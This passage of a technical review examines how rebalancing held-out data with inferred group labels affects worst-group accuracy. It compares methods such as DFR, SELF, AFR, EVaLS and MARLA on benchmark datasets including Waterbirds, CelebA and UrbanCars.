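Correct group labels therefore added about 13 points on CelebA, 6 on MultiNLI and almost nothing on the other two datasets. A method that infers groups is unlikely to gain much more than that in this setting. Its natural baseline is class-balanced retraining, because a comparison with unbalanced retraining would attribute gains to the inferred groups that class labels alone provide.

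### A "free lunch" and a failed explanation

LaBonte and colleagues also tried holding out part of the training set instead of using validation data. They trained a network with balanced classes on 95% of the training set, then retrained its last layer with balanced classes on the remaining 5%. Compared with class-balanced training on the whole training set, WGA rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It did not change on Waterbirds, and on MultiNLI it fell from 67.4% to 64.4%. They called the procedure a "free lunch" because it needs no additional data or labels. They did not explain the gains, which were puzzling because both parts of the training set had the same skewed group proportions.

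In 2025, Hill and colleagues first considered an explanation that did not involve group proportions. During long training, the features of all examples in a class can shrink towards their mean, which is called *neural collapse*. Majority examples dominate the mean, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would suit the majority. Collapse should not affect examples the network has never trained on. When the last layer is refitted to those examples by gradient descent, it gradually moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. According to earlier theory by Chaudhuri and colleagues, that boundary has the best possible WGA under certain conditions.

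To test the first part, Hill and colleagues measured

NC₁ = (1/K) tr( Σ_within Σ_between⁺ ),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_within is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_between is the covariance of the class means themselves, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. NC₁ approaches zero as the features collapse. On all four datasets it fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, even when training lasted more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

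The evidence did not support the second part of the explanation either. The correlation between a group's smallest margin in the held-out data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. The refitted last layer also had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of training steps. Hill and colleagues rejected the explanation and then examined group proportions.

### Setting the ratio in both stages

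Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class from 0.05 to 1.0, setting it separately for the data used to train the network and for the held-out data. They changed the ratio by removing examples, and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant and the classes balanced. A held-out ratio of 1.0 corresponds to DFR. The comparison ERM models also trained on the held-out examples, so both approaches had the same amount of data. Hill and colleagues ran the experiment on all four datasets with three random seeds.

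Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and it tended to do harm when the ratio was lower. A model retrained at a given ratio had about the same WGA as an ERM model trained at that ratio from the start, most strikingly on CivilComments. Average accuracy hardly changed. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network.

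The paper summarises the agreement by correlating the WGA of retrained models with that of ERM models. The average coefficient was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each coefficient appears to be based on five ratios, and the individual values on CelebA range from 0.35 to 0.93. A high correlation also shows only that the two sets of WGA values rise and fall together, and their levels could still differ. The paper lists one coefficient for each *held-out* ratio. If that ratio stayed fixed within each coefficient, the coefficients describe the influence of the training data, and the evidence for balancing held-out data comes from the WGA values themselves.

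The held-out sets must also have been small. If their total size was the same at every ratio, it could not exceed the number of examples available with equal groups, which is about 360 images for CelebA and 45 for Waterbirds, based on the group counts. At a ratio of 0.05, a Waterbirds set of that size would have about one minority image per class. The experiment therefore shows the value of balance when data is scarce, as it is for someone with few minority examples to upsample.

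### The "free lunch" reconsidered

Hill and colleagues next returned to the datasets' natural group proportions. They combined four treatments of the classes in the first stage (no balancing, subsampling, upsampling and upweighting) with the same four in the second. When neither stage balanced the classes, retraining on equally skewed data either lowered WGA or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. Skewed held-out data can therefore help, but apparently only if class balancing or some other intervention changes the weight each group gets.

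This suggests a simpler explanation for the "free lunch". LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by upsampling in both stages, and upsampling harms full-network training on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer undid this harm, so the large gains came partly from a poor starting point. The high WGA on Waterbirds in their main experiments came instead from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. Published results for class upsampling with early stopping support this explanation. LaBonte and colleagues report that this method reached 78.9% on CivilComments, almost as high as the 80.4% from class-balanced retraining.

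In Hill and colleagues' experiments, retraining usually matched the best class-balanced ERM model but did not surpass it. On the datasets with unequal classes, retraining beat that model by at least one standard deviation in three of the 48 combinations, and those three results could easily be due to chance.

WGA also depends on whether the network has already trained on the examples used for retraining. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on the network's own training examples, again with balanced classes. WGA on CivilComments was 61.9%, hardly better than before retraining, whereas held-out examples with the same proportions gave 77.9% in that comparison. This is probably because the network already fits its training examples, which leaves few mistakes for a new last layer to correct. Rebalancing with inferred labels should therefore also work better on data that the network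 has not seen.

### The exception: MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, WGA fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, citing Qiao and colleagues for the view that the best balance on MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups. That view doesn't explain why those proportions work best. In an appendix, Hill and colleagues report a related failure, in which WGA collapsed when they upweighted the groups on MultiNLI during full-network training. They suggest that this put too much weight on noisy minority examples.

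The exception does not mean that MultiNLI's natural proportions are best, because in two of its three classes the natural ratio is between 0.02 and 0.03, below the lowest ratio Hill and colleagues tried. LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing the groups raised WGA from 64.6% to 70.8%. In Stromberg and colleagues' label-noise experiments, errors that kept the minority groups small removed almost all the benefit of balancing. The best ratio evidently depends on the training setup and the amount of data as well as the dataset.

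Group size may also be the wrong thing to adjust here. On MultiNLI, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.6% by upsampling the groups to equal size and 78.0% with the loss-based Group DRO. On the other three datasets, the two methods differed only within the noise. A group can be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity, which copying more of its examples does not address.

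### Subsampling, upsampling and upweighting

The choice of balancing technique matters much more when the whole network trains on the balanced data. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse after upsampling or upweighting the smaller class. They had deliberately trained without early stopping, and for about three times as long as usual on CelebA. They note that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

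When Hill and colleagues used correct group labels to balance the groups instead of the classes, upsampling and upweighting still caused worst-group accuracy to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Group subsampling, unlike class subsampling, did not hurt worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because it keeps every image in the smallest group.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called *mixture balancing*, which removes examples from the larger class until the classes reach a moderate ratio, such as 3:1, and then upsamples the smaller class until they are equal. The smaller class needs fewer repeats, and the larger one keeps more of its variety. Mixture balancing gave the best WGA on Waterbirds (81.1%, at 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1), while plain subsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). Partial upsampling without removing any examples did worse because it left the classes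 unbalanced. They tested the method only on classes, but the same reasoning applies to inferred groups.

The next table compares upsampling and subsampling with oracle group labels. The full-network results are from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, and the last-layer results are from LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 paper. The two papers' setups differ, so the results are best compared within each pair of rows.

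| Part trained on balanced groups | Technique | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | upsampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Whole network | subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Last layer | upsampling | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Last layer | subsampling | 91.6 | 88.1 | 79.2 | 68.3 |

The techniques look equally good in both cases, but the full-network results took far more tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and used true group labels in the validation set to choose among them and decide when to stop training. Someone who has to infer the groups does not have those labels. LaBonte and colleagues did no tuning for the last-layer results.

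Retraining only the last layer is safer because the features cannot change to fit a few repeated examples. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, class-balanced retraining recovered the best class-balanced WGA on CelebA even when upweighting had badly damaged the network. But repeated examples can still hurt last-layer retraining. For DFR on CelebA, Hill and colleagues found subsampling consistently better than upsampling or upweighting, however they had trained the network. LaBonte and colleagues saw a difference of only about one point. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that Hill and colleagues did not penalize large weights, which makes it easier to overfit the repeated images of blond men.

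### When balance cannot matter

Balancing can also fail to help because the model hardly distinguishes the groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the total fixed. Their subgroups share an attribute, such as age or scanner type, and can include examples of every class. For chest X-rays, a model trained on no older patients was as accurate on them as a model trained only on older patients. For images of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Which subgroups would benefit could not be predicted from their rarity, the original model's performance on them or their class imbalance.

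Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the subgroups lie in the pretrained model's features, and they prove one direction of this for last-layer retraining. Suppose that, within each class y, the feature distributions of the two subgroups differ by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no region of feature space has a probability that differs by more than ε between them. Then for any region S and either value a of the attribute,

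| P(z ∈ S | y, a) − P(z ∈ S | y) | ≤ ε.

If S is the region where the last layer predicts class y, the first probability is the accuracy on one group and the second is the accuracy on the whole class. When ε is small, any last layer therefore has similar accuracy on two groups of the same class, whatever data it was trained on.

This is relevant to inferred labels because methods such as GIC also predict the attribute from features. If the features barely separate the groups, the inferred labels will be poor, but balancing would not have helped much anyway. This holds only if the inference method and the classifier use similar features, because a classifier can still be misled by group differences that the inference network misses.

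### From oracle labels to imperfect ones

Results with oracle labels can also be used to predict WGA with imperfect labels. Random label errors leave the minority with a smaller share of its class than intended, and the first table in this section gives the WGA for each share on CelebA. Stromberg and colleagues measured WGA with flipped labels directly, so the predictions can be compared with their measurements. In the table below, the second column gives the minority share after balancing, calculated with their formula. The third gives the predicted WGA, interpolated between the CelebA results of LaBonte and colleagues.

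| Labels flipped | Men in the blond class after balancing | Predicted WGA | WGA measured by Stromberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 88.7 | 86.1 |
| 5% | 27% | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| 20% | 11% | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Classes balanced only | 6% | 71.3 | 73.9 |

The predictions are within three points of the measurements in every row, even though the two research teams used different code and different amounts of data. On CelebA, then, the achieved share of men largely determines WGA, whether it falls short of an equal share by design or because of random label errors. Even a share of about a quarter gives most of the benefit, so labels can be useful even when they are much less accurate than equal groups would require.

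Equal groups may not be necessary even with perfect labels. Pan and colleagues replaced the equal groups in DFR's second stage with unequal proportions from their Gaussian model, keeping the number of examples the same. They report that DFR kept its WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA. Hill and colleagues suggest that DFR is probably an upper limit for any last-layer method without group labels. This is plausible on CelebA, but their MultiNLI results show that equal groups are not always the best target.

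The close match on CelebA also depends on the flips being random. LaBonte and colleagues likewise drew the remaining men at random from all blond men. If the errors were systematic, as GIC's are, an inferred group with the same share of men would be less varied, and WGA could fall below the prediction.

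## Benchmark results for methods that rebalance with inferred labels

Published scores suggest that methods that infer group labels keep most of DFR's gain over ERM. But the scores overstate what the inferred labels contribute, because nearly all of these methods still use true group labels to choose their settings, and class balance alone produces much of the gain. On held-out data with correct labels, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by about 13 points more than balancing the classes did on CelebA, and by about 6 points more on MultiNLI.

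### Three ways to rebalance held-out data

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which LaBonte and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses examples on which two models disagree.

1. Train a network with ERM, and save a copy from earlier in training (after 10%, 20% or 50% of the run).
2. Run both versions on the held-out data and measure how far their predicted class probabilities differ on each example.
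3. Keep the n examples with the largest difference, where n is 20, 100 or 500.
4. Starting from the ERM model's last layer, continue training that layer on these examples, drawing the classes equally often.

LaBonte and colleagues prove in a simplified model that minority examples cause more disagreement. Suppose each version's output is

f(x) = α φ_core(x) + β φ_sp(x) + other terms,

where φ_core is the feature that determines the class and φ_sp is the spurious one. Both versions share the same features and other terms, and α + β is the same for both. Their outputs then differ by

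f_ERM(x) − f_early(x) = (β_ERM − β_early) (φ_sp(x) − φ_core(x)).

If the two features have sizes c and d, the disagreement is proportional to |c − d| for majority examples, where the features have the same sign and partly cancel, and to c + d for minority examples, where they have opposite signs and add up. This holds whichever version relies more on the spurious feature. JTT's rule is less flexible, because it relies on the early model doing badly on the minority. That assumption fails on CivilComments, where WGA falls during ERM training.

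Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) keeps every held-out example but gives more weight to those the ERM model predicts badly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%, with weights

w ∝ exp(−γp) / n_y.

Here p is the probability the ERM model gives to the correct class, and n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class. At γ = 0, AFR only balances the classes. At γ = 4.4, an example the model gets completely wrong counts about 81 times as much as one it gets completely right. On Waterbirds, that setting gave the two minority groups 15% and 31% of the total weight, though they make up about 4% and 1% of the images. A penalty on the distance from the original last layer limits the damage to the majority groups.

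EVaLS retrains the last layer on the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class from half of the validation set. Ghaznavi and colleagues report two versions. EVaLS-GL chooses k and the other settings using true group labels, while plain EVaLS chooses them using inferred subsets of the validation data.

### Scores from 2023 and 2024

The table gives WGA in per cent.

| Method | True group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Source |
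|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 | LaBonte and colleagues |
| SELF, random examples | tuning | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 | LaBonte and colleagues |
| SELF | tuning | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 | LaBonte and colleagues |
| DFR | retraining | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 | LaBonte and colleagues |
| AFR | tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 73.4 | Qiu and colleagues |
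| ERM | nothing | 66.4 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 64.8 | Ghaznavi and colleagues |
| EVaLS-GL | tuning | 89.4 | 84.6 | 68.0 | 75.1 | Ghaznavi and colleagues |
| EVaLS | nothing | 88.4 | 85.3 | – | – | Ghaznavi and colleagues |
| DFR | retraining and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

SELF, AFR and EVaLS achieve between three quarters and all of DFR's gain over ERM on every dataset, measured from the ERM score each paper uses. But ERM is a weak baseline. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, class-balanced retraining, which needs no group labels or tuning, reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.7% on CelebA and 80.4% on CivilComments. SELF scored 10 points higher than class-balanced retraining on CelebA and 6 points higher on MultiNLI, but 1 point lower on CivilComments.

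The Waterbirds results are not directly comparable across methods, because the methods retrain on differently balanced data. SELF and EVaLS retrain on validation images, whose backgrounds are already balanced within each class. AFR retrains on held-out training images, where only 5% of each class is in the minority. LaBonte and colleagues reached at most 77.4% with class-balanced retraining on such images. The two papers' setups differ, but AFR's 90.4% is so much higher that its weighting of the images very probably helped. AFR's result is the best evidence in the table that inferring the minority can replace group labels.

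### How much the choice of examples contributes

The row for random examples is a control, in which LaBonte and colleagues picked the n examples at random but otherwise followed the SELF procedure, including tuning with group labels. The control reached 80.2% on CelebA, so choosing examples by disagreement added less than four points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the control varied by 6.4 points between runs. Random examples did slightly better than disagreement on CivilComments, and disagreement was well ahead only on MultiNLI.

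LaBonte and colleagues also counted how many of the chosen examples came from the worst groups. They compared choosing examples by disagreement with choosing those that a model misclassified most badly, and with choosing those on which the ERM model disagreed with a copy of itself that had some last-layer inputs randomly switched off (dropout). All figures are percentages.

| Rule for choosing examples | CelebA, worst-group share | CelebA, WGA | CivilComments, worst-group share | CivilComments, WGA | MultiNLI, worst-group share | MultiNLI, WGA |
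|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM errors | 25 | 85 | 51 | 64 | 4 | 65 |
| Early model's errors | 7 | 83 | 37 | 68 | 20 | 68 |
| Dropout disagreement | 13 | 82 | 13 | 79 | 3 | 66 |
| Early-model disagreement (SELF) | 2 | 84 | 24 | 79 | 4 | 71 |
| All held-out data | 1 | – | 7 | – | 2 | – |
| Equal groups | 25 | – | 25 | – | 33 | – |

These WGA figures come from an appendix. They match the paper's main results for SELF but differ by up to nine points for some other rules. A larger share of minority examples did not reliably raise WGA. SELF reached 84% on CelebA with a set that was 2% blond men, at most ten photographs. On CivilComments, the ERM model's errors contained far more of the worst group than any other selection but gave the lowest WGA.

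The likely reason is that the model cannot learn to classify many of its worst errors by retraining only the last layer. After retraining on ERM errors, it correctly classified only 0.4% of the retraining examples on CivilComments and 0.2% on MultiNLI. After retraining on SELF's disagreements, it correctly classified 58% and 53%. Errors include mislabelled and ambiguous examples as well as minority ones, and giving the mislabelled and ambiguous examples more weight provides no useful evidence about the minority.

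Qiu and colleagues measured how much AFR's imperfect weights lower worst-group accuracy. They refitted the last layer on the same CelebA images with weights that balanced the true groups, and worst-group accuracy reached as much as 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR. AFR's weights gave blond men too little weight at γ = 0. Raising γ to 4 gave blond women so much weight that accuracy on non-blond people dropped.

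A better weighting formula would not have balanced the groups in CelebA. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network solely to choose weights that would balance the groups, based on the ERM model's predictions and the class labels, and it failed too. A rule that uses only predictions and classes cannot distinguish a misclassified blond woman from a misclassified blond man. The learned weights also followed roughly the same exponential curve as AFR's, so AFR seems to be close to the best such rule.

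The benefit of AFR's weights over class balancing alone is less clear on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues report that WGA barely changes with γ on this dataset. If that includes γ = 0, where AFR only balances the classes, the inferred part of the weights contributed very little there.

### The cost of tuning with group labels

SELF, AFR and EVaLS-GL never retrain on group labels, but they need them to choose their settings. Anyone with those labels could retrain on them instead. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) tested this in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* with their method, CROIS. They trained a network with ERM, refitted its last layer with Group DRO on half of the labelled validation set, and used the other half to choose the model. CROIS had a WGA of 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 70.3% on CivilComments and 77.4% on MultiNLI. AFR had a lower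 WGA on all four datasets, by more than six points on CelebA.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared CROIS with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which trains a network on the validation set's group labels, uses it to predict group labels for the training set, and applies Group DRO. CROIS did better than SSA on three of the four datasets, the exception being CelebA, where SSA reached 89.8%. With only 5% of the validation labels, CROIS still reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, after some extra tuning.

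Methods that infer groups do better than those that retrain on group labels when labels are even scarcer. Qiu and colleagues gave AFR and DFR the same small part of the labelled validation set, which AFR used for tuning and DFR used for retraining. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds labels, about five images, AFR did almost as well as with all of them, while DFR overfitted and did worse than ERM. AFR was well ahead on three of the four datasets when labels were very scarce. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

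### Results from 2026 without group labels

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports new runs in which all but one method had no group labels, even for tuning. Their settings were chosen to maximize the lowest accuracy on any class. SELF and EVaLS scored far below their published results.

| WGA without group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
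|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 2.3 |
| SELF | 77.4 ± 4.4 | 43.6 ± 10.2 | 36.9 ± 23.7 | 20.9 ± 6.9 |
| EVaLS | 80.7 ± 4.8 | 58.3 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 20.0 | 40.6 ± 9.8 |
| DFR without group labels | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.1 | 63.8 ± 0.0 |
| MARLA | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 0.1 |

On CelebA, SELF's worst-group accuracy fell from 83.9% to 43.6% and EVaLS's from 85.3% to 58.3%. Missing group labels are unlikely to explain all of this. SELF's average accuracy was only 56%, so its retrained classifiers were also failing on images outside the worst group. EVaLS had reached its original score without group labels, by tuning on inferred subsets. Qiao and colleagues' GSR, the only method with group-labelled validation examples, scored 39.6%, again below ERM. These methods are baselines for the paper's own method, MARLA, and the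 runs probably understate what careful tuning could achieve. The results still suggest that SELF and EVaLS can do serious harm when nobody can measure worst-group accuracy.

Rebalancing with inferred labels is riskier when ERM already performs well on every group. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, ERM's WGA was 93.3%. Without group labels, AFR scored 52.7%, SELF 46.7% and EVaLS 43.0%. On such data, a model's errors are more likely to be unusual or ambiguous cases than members of a group on which it performs poorly.

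MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation) uses AFR's weights without the class factor, so it also rebalances with an inferred signal, but it restricts how the last layer can change. It calculates the weighted covariance of the features,

Σ_w = Σᵢ μᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

where zᵢ are the features of example i, μᵢ is its weight and z̄ is the weighted mean. It then takes the k directions in which the features vary most and adjusts the class scores only along those. When the paper let the whole last layer change instead, WGA dropped from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. With noisy inferred weights, then, limiting the update can matter as much as choosing the weights. Giving MARLA true group labels for tuning raised its WGA by no more than about two points on any of the four standard datasets.

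The best 2026 scores for methods that use inferred groups, including those of Garg and colleagues' classification tree, are close to the best from 2023 and 2024. On CelebA, they are still slightly below DFR's.

### Better labels with the same final training

The methods compared above differ in both their labels and their training method. Han and Zou varied the two separately. They inferred groups in three ways (from an ERM model's errors, with EIIL's search for environments, and with GIC) and used each set of labels with the same four training methods. All four methods trained a new classifier on the training set, so the experiment tests the quality of the labels, not the rebalancing of validation data. The table also includes Han and Zou's scores for Group DRO and Mixup with true group labels, where the Mixup scores are the LISA results.

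| Final training | Waterbirds: ERM errors | EIIL | GIC | True labels | CelebA: ERM errors | EIIL | GIC | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6 | 77.2 | 80.2 | 89.9 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 87.2 |
| Subsampling | 79.4 | 81.9 | 83.5 | – | 78.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 | – |
| Upsampling | 83.8 | 81.3 | 84.1 | – | 81.5 | 84.8 | 87.2 | – |
| Mixup | 82.1 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 80.6 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

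GIC's labels gave the highest WGA in all eight comparisons. On CelebA, the gain over ERM errors was 4.9 to 8.8 points. On Waterbirds, it was 4.1 to 4.6 points for three of the methods but only 0.3 points with upsampling (84.1% against 83.8%), well within the variation between runs.

Tuning may explain this exception. Han and Zou took the settings for upsampling from JTT, and the scores for upsampling ERM errors are identical to those they list for JTT. The number of copies would therefore suit JTT's large, imprecise error set better than GIC's. Upsampling on Waterbirds is also the only case where EIIL's labels did worse than ERM errors.

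Inferred labels kept much of the gain in worst-group accuracy that true labels gave over an ordinary ERM model, which scored 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA. With Mixup, GIC's labels kept 89% of that gain on Waterbirds and all of it on CelebA. With Group DRO, they kept 64% and 87%. Labels inferred from ERM errors already kept between 70% and 80% with Mixup, so better inference recovered much of the remainder. On CivilComments, GIC with Mixup reached 72.5% and LISA reached 72.6%.

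All of these runs used worst-group accuracy on the true validation groups for early stopping, so the scores do not apply to a setting without any group labels.

### Whether precision or recall matters more

GIC found more than 60% of the minority examples on every dataset and more than 80% on CMNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. Han and Zou report that its recall was consistently higher than that of ERM errors and EIIL, and its precision was higher on almost all datasets. Because recall and precision usually improved together, the comparison cannot separate their effects on worst-group accuracy.

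On CelebA, 91.7% of GIC's errors were women labelled as men. Suppose the same proportion held among blond people and GIC found 80% of the 1,387 blond men in the training set. It would miss 277 men and wrongly label about 3,060 blond women as men, so only 27% of the people it labelled as blond men would be men. If it found 90% of the blond men, that share would be 45%. Errors on this scale would justify Han and Zou's warning about resampling. The errors were less one-sided on Waterbirds, where 71.3% were water backgrounds labelled as land.

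In an August 2026 report, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar argues for tolerating such errors. The method blurs each training image and flags it if a fully trained ERM model changes its prediction. The idea is that the model handles majority images with a simple shared rule, which still works after blurring, but has memorised fine details of the minority images. Flagging requires no group labels or early stopping. The flagged and unflagged images in each class form the inferred groups, and a new network trains on equal numbers from each group.

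On Waterbirds, the rule flagged 462 images, about twice the true number of minority images, with 70.4% recall and 36.6% precision. WGA still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups in the same setup. The inferred labels therefore gave more than four fifths of the gain from true labels. Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to a majority image does little harm.

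The results for each class suggest otherwise. The shares in this table follow from the number of images flagged in each true group.

| | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71% | 70% |
| Precision | 34% | 51% |
| Minority share of the class before balancing | 5% | 5% |
| Minority share after balancing on inferred groups | 18% | 26% |
| Minority-group accuracy, ERM | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| Minority-group accuracy, inferred groups | 81.0% | 80.8% |
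| Minority-group accuracy, true groups | 89.7% | 85.8% |

Recall was almost the same in the two classes, but precision was much higher for waterbirds. The waterbird minority got 82% of the improvement that true labels gave it, and the landbird minority only 27%. Part of the difference must come from class balancing, which favoured waterbirds by raising their share from 23% to 50%. But the figures fit the view that false positives are harmful because they take weight that the minority would otherwise get.

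The same arithmetic shows that false positives limit the balance more than missed examples do. If the rule had found every landbird on water but made the same number of false positives, that group's share after balancing would have risen only from 18% to 21%. With no false positives and the same number of missed examples, the share would have been 51%. When flagged examples make up half of a class, the minority group's share is roughly half the rule's precision.

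However, full balance may not be necessary. In the CelebA experiments with oracle labels, a minority share of about a quarter gave most of the gain in worst-group accuracy. A precision of about 50% would achieve that share. Above that, recall probably matters more, because missed examples lose weight and the flagged ones cover less of the variety in the group. This estimate assumes random errors and comes from last-layer retraining on a single dataset.

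The evidence from Kumar is also thin because it comes from one run on one dataset with one blur setting and no class-balanced control. The ERM model had an unusually low WGA, which left more room for improvement. The 23.5-point gain is too large to attribute to sampling noise in the test set, but the share of the oracle gain it represents could easily differ in another run.

### Why scores from different papers cannot isolate rebalancing

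The ERM baselines differ widely between papers. On Waterbirds, Kumar reports a WGA of 57.3% for ERM, Han and Zou report 62.6%, Ghaznavi and colleagues report 66.4%, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports 69.1%, and LaBonte and colleagues report 72.4%. This 15-point range is about three times that of the published scores for SELF, AFR and EVaLS on the same dataset.

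Some tables mix scores from several papers. Qiu and colleagues ran AFR themselves but copied the ERM and DFR scores for the four standard datasets. Ghaznavi and colleagues copied SELF's scores on CelebA and MultiNLI, and list 66.0% for it on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues had reported 79.1%. The CivilComments scores probably differ because one paper used the version with 4 groups and the other used the version with 16. Copying can also introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues give JTT's WGA on CelebA as 88.1%, while Liu and colleagues reported 81.1%. The higher figure must be a mistake, since it exceeds the average accuracy of 88.0% in the same row.

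The final training step can change worst-group accuracy by more than the differences between methods, even when the labels and features are identical. Nguyen and colleagues used three techniques to refit the last layer of the same networks with true group labels.

| Last-layer technique, true labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 87.1 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 67.0 |
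| Subsampling | 81.1 | 86.1 | 59.3 | 64.0 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.1 | 78.0 |

With label quality unchanged, the choice of technique made a difference of 5 to 14 points. SELF, AFR and EVaLS also differ in this step. SELF continues training from the ERM model's last layer, AFR penalises distance from it, and EVaLS usually fits a new one. They also hold out different data and search over different settings.

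To isolate the effect of rebalancing, an experiment would have to change only the example weights and keep the network, the held-out examples and the fitting procedure fixed. It would compare inferred groups with true groups, class balancing alone and randomly chosen examples. Qiu and colleagues compare inferred groups with true groups on CelebA, and LaBonte and colleagues test random selection, but no single published experiment makes all three comparisons.

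## Results where the inferred groups miss the real problem

Each of the four standard datasets has one annotated spurious attribute, and WGA measures how well a method handles that attribute. Other datasets have several spurious attributes, or a rare group that is not tied to one. On these datasets, balancing the groups may do little for the examples the model classifies worst, even if the group labels are accurate.

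### Two spurious attributes, only one of them labelled

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested models on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures. The task is to tell two kinds of car apart, and both the background and an object beside the car usually match the kind of car. They found that correcting a model's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on others.

Ghaznavi and colleagues compared several methods on UrbanCars. Where a method needed group labels, they supplied labels for only one of the two attributes. They measured accuracy on all eight combinations of class, background and object.

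| Method | Labels for one attribute used for | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 18.7 ± 2.0 |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 73.1 |
| DFR | retraining and tuning | 79.6 ± 2.2 |
| AFR | tuning | 80.2 ± 2.0 |
| SELF | tuning | 83.2 ± 0.8 |
| EVaLS-GL | tuning | 83.5 ± 1.7 |
| EVaLS | nothing | 82.1 ± 0.9 |

EVaLS, which samples high-loss and low-loss examples and uses no group labels, beat DFR by 2.5 points. That lead would be only one or two images if the 500 test images were split equally into eight groups of about 62. DFR gained 61 points over ERM with labels for a single attribute, probably because ERM does worst when both cues mislead it, and removing one of them helps a great deal.

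The difference is clearer on Dominoes-CMF, which Ghaznavi and colleagues built for this purpose. The top half of each image shows the class, either a vehicle or an animal. The bottom half shows either a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, in red or green. Digits appear with 75% of the vehicles, and clothing with 75% of the animals. The bottom half is red for 85%, 90% or 95% of the vehicles, depending on the version, and green for the same share of the animals. DFR and EVaLS-GL had labels for the style of the bottom half (digit or clothing) but not for its colour.

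Balancing on style cannot weaken the link between class and colour here, because style and colour are independent within each class. In the 95% version, 95% of the vehicles with digits are red, as are 95% of those with clothing, so any mixture of the two is also 95% red. Balancing raises the share of green vehicles with clothing, for which both cues are misleading, only from 1.25% to 2.5% of the vehicles.

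| WGA over eight groups | Colour matches 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 1.0 | 36.8 ± 2.0 |
| DFR with style labels | 70.7 ± 0.5 | 60.2 ± 1.2 | 42.7 ± 2.7 |
| EVaLS-GL, tuned with style labels | 70.1 ± 2.9 | 63.6 ± 1.3 | 48.5 ± 0.8 |
| EVaLS | 73.0 ± 4.8 | 67.1 ± 4.2 | 51.2 ± 1.4 |

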